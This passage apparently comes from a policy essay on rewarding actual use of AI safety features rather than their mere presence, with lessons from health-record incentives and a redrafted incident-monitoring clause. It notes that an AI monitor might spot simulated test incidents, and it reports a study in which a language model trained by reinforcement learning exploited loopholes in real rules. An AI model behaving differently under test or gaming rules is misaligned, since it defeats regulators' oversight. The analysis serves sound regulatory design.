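Most of that figure comes from missing documentation. Twelve of the 14 couldn't produce the right documents, such as a security risk analysis, and some of them may have used electronic records every day. Only one clearly used the technology too little, seeing less than 20 percent of patients at a location that had the technology. The rule required at least 50 percent.

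Even documented use could be pointless. *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017) describes a requirement to adopt secure e-mail and count the messages sent. Many organizations met it by setting up "dead letter boxes" and sending messages to them, without ensuring that any patient benefited. Rusty Frantz, the chief executive of a medical records company, described the industry's attitude to the money as "I have to check these boxes to get there" (quoted in MDedge).

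John Halamka had enthusiastically backed the program, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Halamka and Tripathi also blame the timing. They write that policymakers "gave clinicians suboptimal cars, didn't build roads, and then blamed them for not driving." The program required doctors to exchange records before anyone had built a national directory of doctors' electronic addresses or a reliable way to match patients between systems.

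The benefit to patients is harder to establish than the rise in adoption. Murphy, Wang and Boland (2020), in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, studied 2,362 hospitals in 2016. On average, the hospitals gave 89.7 percent of patients online access to their records, but only 12.4 percent of patients used it. Hospitals that far exceeded the minimum requirements did not consistently do better on patient satisfaction, spending or infections. Nearly all hospitals had electronic records by then, so the study can't show what would have happened without them. Murphy and colleagues note that the evidence of safety benefits is stronger in studies that compare full electronic records with few or none.

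A test run by the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals, comes closer to measuring use. Staff enter 10 to 14 fictional patients into the hospital's live record system and try to order drugs that would harm them. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning. Each hospital gets slightly different questions, so it can't prepare for a known list.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used this test on one company's drug-warning product. With every warning switched on, the product scored 94 percent. Hospitals using it averaged 61 percent in 2017 and 69 percent in 2019, and their 2018 scores ranged from 24 to 100 percent. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation, so the difference came mostly from how each hospital had set up the product.

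Some of the researchers work for the product's maker, which might prefer to blame its customers. Hospitals may also have had good reasons to turn off some warnings, since staff who see too many start to ignore them. Even so, a certificate based on the factory settings would have been a poor guide to how well patients were protected.

### The drafting procedure

A legislature that wants to credit use in an AI rule could take seven steps:

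1. Name the effect in terms that someone can measure. If the aim of the flex-fuel credit had been to cut gasoline use by a stated amount, its defenders could not have counted the vehicles as a success. Offering the credit to some firms a year or two before others would also create a comparison like the one between hospitals.

2. Start the credit at zero. A firm that gets full credit without evidence has no reason to produce any. EPA's F-factor started this way, before a generous general figure replaced the zero.

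3. Let each firm prove its own use. The firm usually has the records, and it can often increase use through defaults, reminders or prices. It has more reason to do so if the credit depends on its own results, since an industry average would reward its competitors just as much.

4. Measure use in deployment, through logs or a random sample that someone else chooses. The sample can be small. With 100 doctors, the HHS Office of Inspector General could put the failure rate among a quarter of a million at roughly 8 to 22 percent. If the product already records its own use, as cars with on-board fuel meters do, complete logs may be cheaper than a survey.

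5. Stop the credit from offsetting other duties. A hospital with a dead letter box might get money it didn't deserve, but it didn't get permission to drop another safety measure. Some measurements of use will be wrong, and this step keeps those errors from weakening other protections.

6. Cap the credit. A cap limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. It should be lower than the estimated value of the effect, so that the public still gains if firms somewhat overstate their use.

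7. Set a date on which the credit lapses unless the regulator renews it using new data. Otherwise an outdated figure can stay in force by default, as EPA's 14 percent did. The law should also fund the data collection, or the regulator may have nothing new to consider when the date arrives.

Firms could reasonably object that they can't invest in a feature if the credit for it might soon disappear. Regulators can address this by matching the credit's length to the investment. A credit for a chip design might need to last five years, and one for a software filter only a year. Medicare shrank its payments on a set schedule, so doctors knew years in advance what to expect.

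### One safe harbor, written twice

O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of complying with regulations, such as running evaluations and reporting incidents. They suggest that a company that properly uses a government-approved system of this kind could get something in return. It might face fewer inspections, benefit from a presumption that it complied, or even gain protection from negligence suits. A clause based on the presumption might read:

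> The regulator shall presume that a developer has met its duty to detect and report serious incidents if the developer has properly implemented an approved monitoring system. The regulator may rebut this presumption with evidence.

This clause presumes that an approved and installed system works. The regulator would receive a certificate for the product and a statement that the developer had installed it. To rebut the presumption, the regulator would have to show that the developer had missed incidents, and the best evidence would be on the developer's servers.

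O'Keefe and Frazier are aware of the danger. They would deny protection to companies that gave the system misleading information, and they want regulators to be confident that it works in deployment. The regulator would still need a way to find out. A version that follows the seven steps might read:

> The purpose of this section is to increase the share of serious incidents that developers detect and report within 72 hours. A developer receives no credit for a monitoring system until the regulator accepts evidence of its use. The developer may submit evidence from the past 12 months of (a) the share of its AI agents' working hours that the system monitored and (b) the share of simulated incidents that the developer detected and reported in time. It must also list any real incidents that outsiders noticed first. An independent auditor chooses which logs to check and runs the simulated incidents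 without warning the staff on duty. The regulator multiplies share (a) by share (b), using the low end of any statistical range, and then by 50 percent. It reduces any fine for failing to report an incident by the resulting percentage. The credit does not affect any other duty or anyone's right to sue. The credit ends after 12 months, or when the developer substantially changes the system, unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence.

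Suppose a developer's system monitors 80 percent of its agents' working hours, and the developer catches 42 of 60 simulated incidents. That is 70 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 80 percent. Using the low end of that range, the credit is 0.80 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 23 percent, which reduces a $1 million fine to $770,000. If the developer had installed the system but switched it off, it would get no credit. Agreeing to more tests would narrow the range and probably earn the developer a larger credit.

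| Evidence the regulator receives | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Logs of when the system ran and which agents it monitored | The system was off, or covered only some agents |
| The time of each simulated incident, detection and report | The system missed incidents, or staff ignored its alerts |
| Real incidents that outsiders noticed first | Good results in simulations but not in practice |
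| A record of changes to the system | Last year's results no longer apply |

A monitoring system that is itself an AI model might recognize the incidents in the simulations as simulated, a weakness shared with other behavioral tests. The list of real incidents is a partial check on this.

### What proof of use costs

Measuring use can intrude on users' privacy, but regulators often need only a count. A company doesn't have to read any conversations to count the teenagers' accounts that have a safety control switched on. Leapfrog's test avoids the problem by using fictional patients. Other questions require reading real conversations, such as whether a filter blocks people who are asking for help. For those, an auditor could read a small random sample with the names removed and report only totals. People can sometimes be recognized without their names, so a regulator may have to accept a less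 accurate measure.

Monitoring logs could expose trade secrets by showing competitors how a company's systems work. An outside auditor could see the full records and keep them confidential, as in Illinois's planned audits. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could also use AI to answer companies' questions about compliance, without human officials seeing the information unless a dispute arose. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the work of the auditor or the AI.

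Proving use would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $200,000 audit would take 0.04 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million and 4 percent from one with $5 million. Murphy and colleagues describe a similar divide in health care, where large urban teaching hospitals tended to achieve meaningful use early while small rural ones lagged. If the credit is optional, a small firm can ignore it and meet the underlying duty, but its larger rivals will then get a discount that it can't afford to earn.

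A free public test would narrow that gap. Halamka and Tripathi proposed one in which companies would show that their health record systems could read and write records on a public server.

Bad measures are probably the hardest problem. Halamka and Tripathi write that collecting data on quality made record systems much harder to use, with little benefit. Regulators can reduce this burden by using logs the product already produces. They should also check whether firms that score high on a measure have better outcomes, as Murphy and colleagues did for hospitals, and drop the measure if those firms don't. This check won't work for rare catastrophes, because there will be too few to compare.

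### Tools that might make proof cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect automation to make compliance cheaper. They don't expect automation to replace data center guards or every person who probes a model for weaknesses, and it can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

They also propose delaying some rules until the necessary tools exist. Their example is a law against exporting models without permission if those models could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the government found a tool that could identify the models the law covered. The tool would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and have false positive and false negative rates of 1 percent or less.

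This assumes that someone can measure those error rates. As with the stop-button drills, good evidence of a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 300 tests without a miss. Here, each test would need a model known to be dangerous. There may not be 300 such models, and nobody should build them for a test. The proposal also assumes that the tool will be ready before the danger arises, though O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could take effect too late.

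*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes statistical certification based on aviation. A public authority would decide how often a system may fail and under what conditions. Testers would then give the system many slightly altered inputs, such as street scenes with added glare, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate without needing access to the model's internals. It would be useful in itself for officials to set an acceptable failure rate in public, since AI companies' safety frameworks rarely define one clearly.

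The certificate is valid only if the tested conditions match real ones and nobody is deliberately attacking the system. The method also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, but they often don't when testers add typing errors to a language model's input.

Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many tests are needed to estimate a failure rate. It takes about 23,000 sampled inputs to be 99 percent sure that the true rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate. For a margin of one in a billion, the scale of the limit they borrow from aviation for automatic brakes, it takes about 2.3 × 10^18. The method therefore suits fairly common failures much better than rare catastrophes.

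Auditors could also use secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In the monitoring example, the developer would supply encrypted logs and the auditor would supply a program to count the monitored hours. Only the agreed totals would come out, and hardware attestation would let both sides confirm which program had run. This would protect trade secrets and users' privacy, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody had found a way into the sealed area. They would also need another way to confirm that the logs were genuine and complete, because the total would be wrong if the developer left out half its servers.

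### Testing a draft for loopholes

The redrafted clause has at least one loophole. A developer could raise the monitored share of hours by giving trivial work to thousands of closely monitored agents, while leaving a few risky agents unmonitored.

AI could help drafters find gaps like this. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 sets of real rules that authorities had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments, built a simulation around each set, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write plans that scored well under the rules. They didn't tell the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited loopholes matching 61 percent of the amendments.

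Much of this ability didn't come from the training. Without the training, the same model found 54 percent when the researchers sampled many plans. The amendments are public, so the model's earlier training data may have covered some of them. But the trained model also found about half of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in invented rules.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation. A second AI model worked out the consequences of each plan and judged whether the plan matched a historical fix. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 of those judgments, but no real agency or court responded to the plans. The experiment is good evidence that models can find gaps in written rules, but much weaker evidence that the plans would work in practice.

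Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules this way before they take effect, with human experts checking each supposed loophole. Companies can run the same search once a bill is public, so drafters have good reason to run it first.

The experiment also suggests that drafters should be careful about how they close a loophole. Whenever the model exploited one, the researchers added a rule against it, but many of these rules blocked only the plan as worded, and the model found another way to do much the same thing. Excluding idle agents in the monitoring clause would fail in the same way, because the developer could keep them busy with trivial tasks. It would be better to base the credit on the least-monitored part of the developer's operations, so that the developer would gain nothing by adding well-monitored hours elsewhere.

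A test like this would probably have made little difference to the flex-fuel credit, because its drafters already knew about the main gap.

### When to credit capability anyway

Sometimes people can't use a capability until it is widespread, and a credit for use would then reward nobody. A platform has little reason to build software that reads hidden marks on AI-made images until AI tools add those marks. Location checks on chips also have limited value for export officials while most chips can't perform them. Crediting capability makes sense in these cases, as long as the credit is small and temporary.

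The health records program did this through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. According to the Illinois Department of Healthcare and Family Services, Medicaid paid providers for adopting, implementing or upgrading a record system as well as for using it meaningfully. CMS's figures list payments for adoption as first-year payments. The last Medicaid payments were for program year 2021. Hospitals still have to show meaningful use to avoid a cut in their Medicare payments, according to CMS's *Submission of Information for the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program*.

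A credit is small if it roughly covers the cost of adding the capability. The flex-fuel credit was larger, worth more to carmakers than the E85 equipment cost them.

The law also needs to make someone responsible for anything else that use requires. The flex-fuel credit made nobody responsible for E85 pumps, but California has given large platforms a deadline to start detecting the marks that AI tools embed.

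A temporary credit should have a checkpoint as well as an end date. If use hasn't reached a stated level after three years, for example, the credit should end early, because capability isn't leading to use as expected. This checkpoint would probably have ended the flex-fuel credit early, since E85 remained a tiny share of the vehicles' fuel even as the fleet grew.
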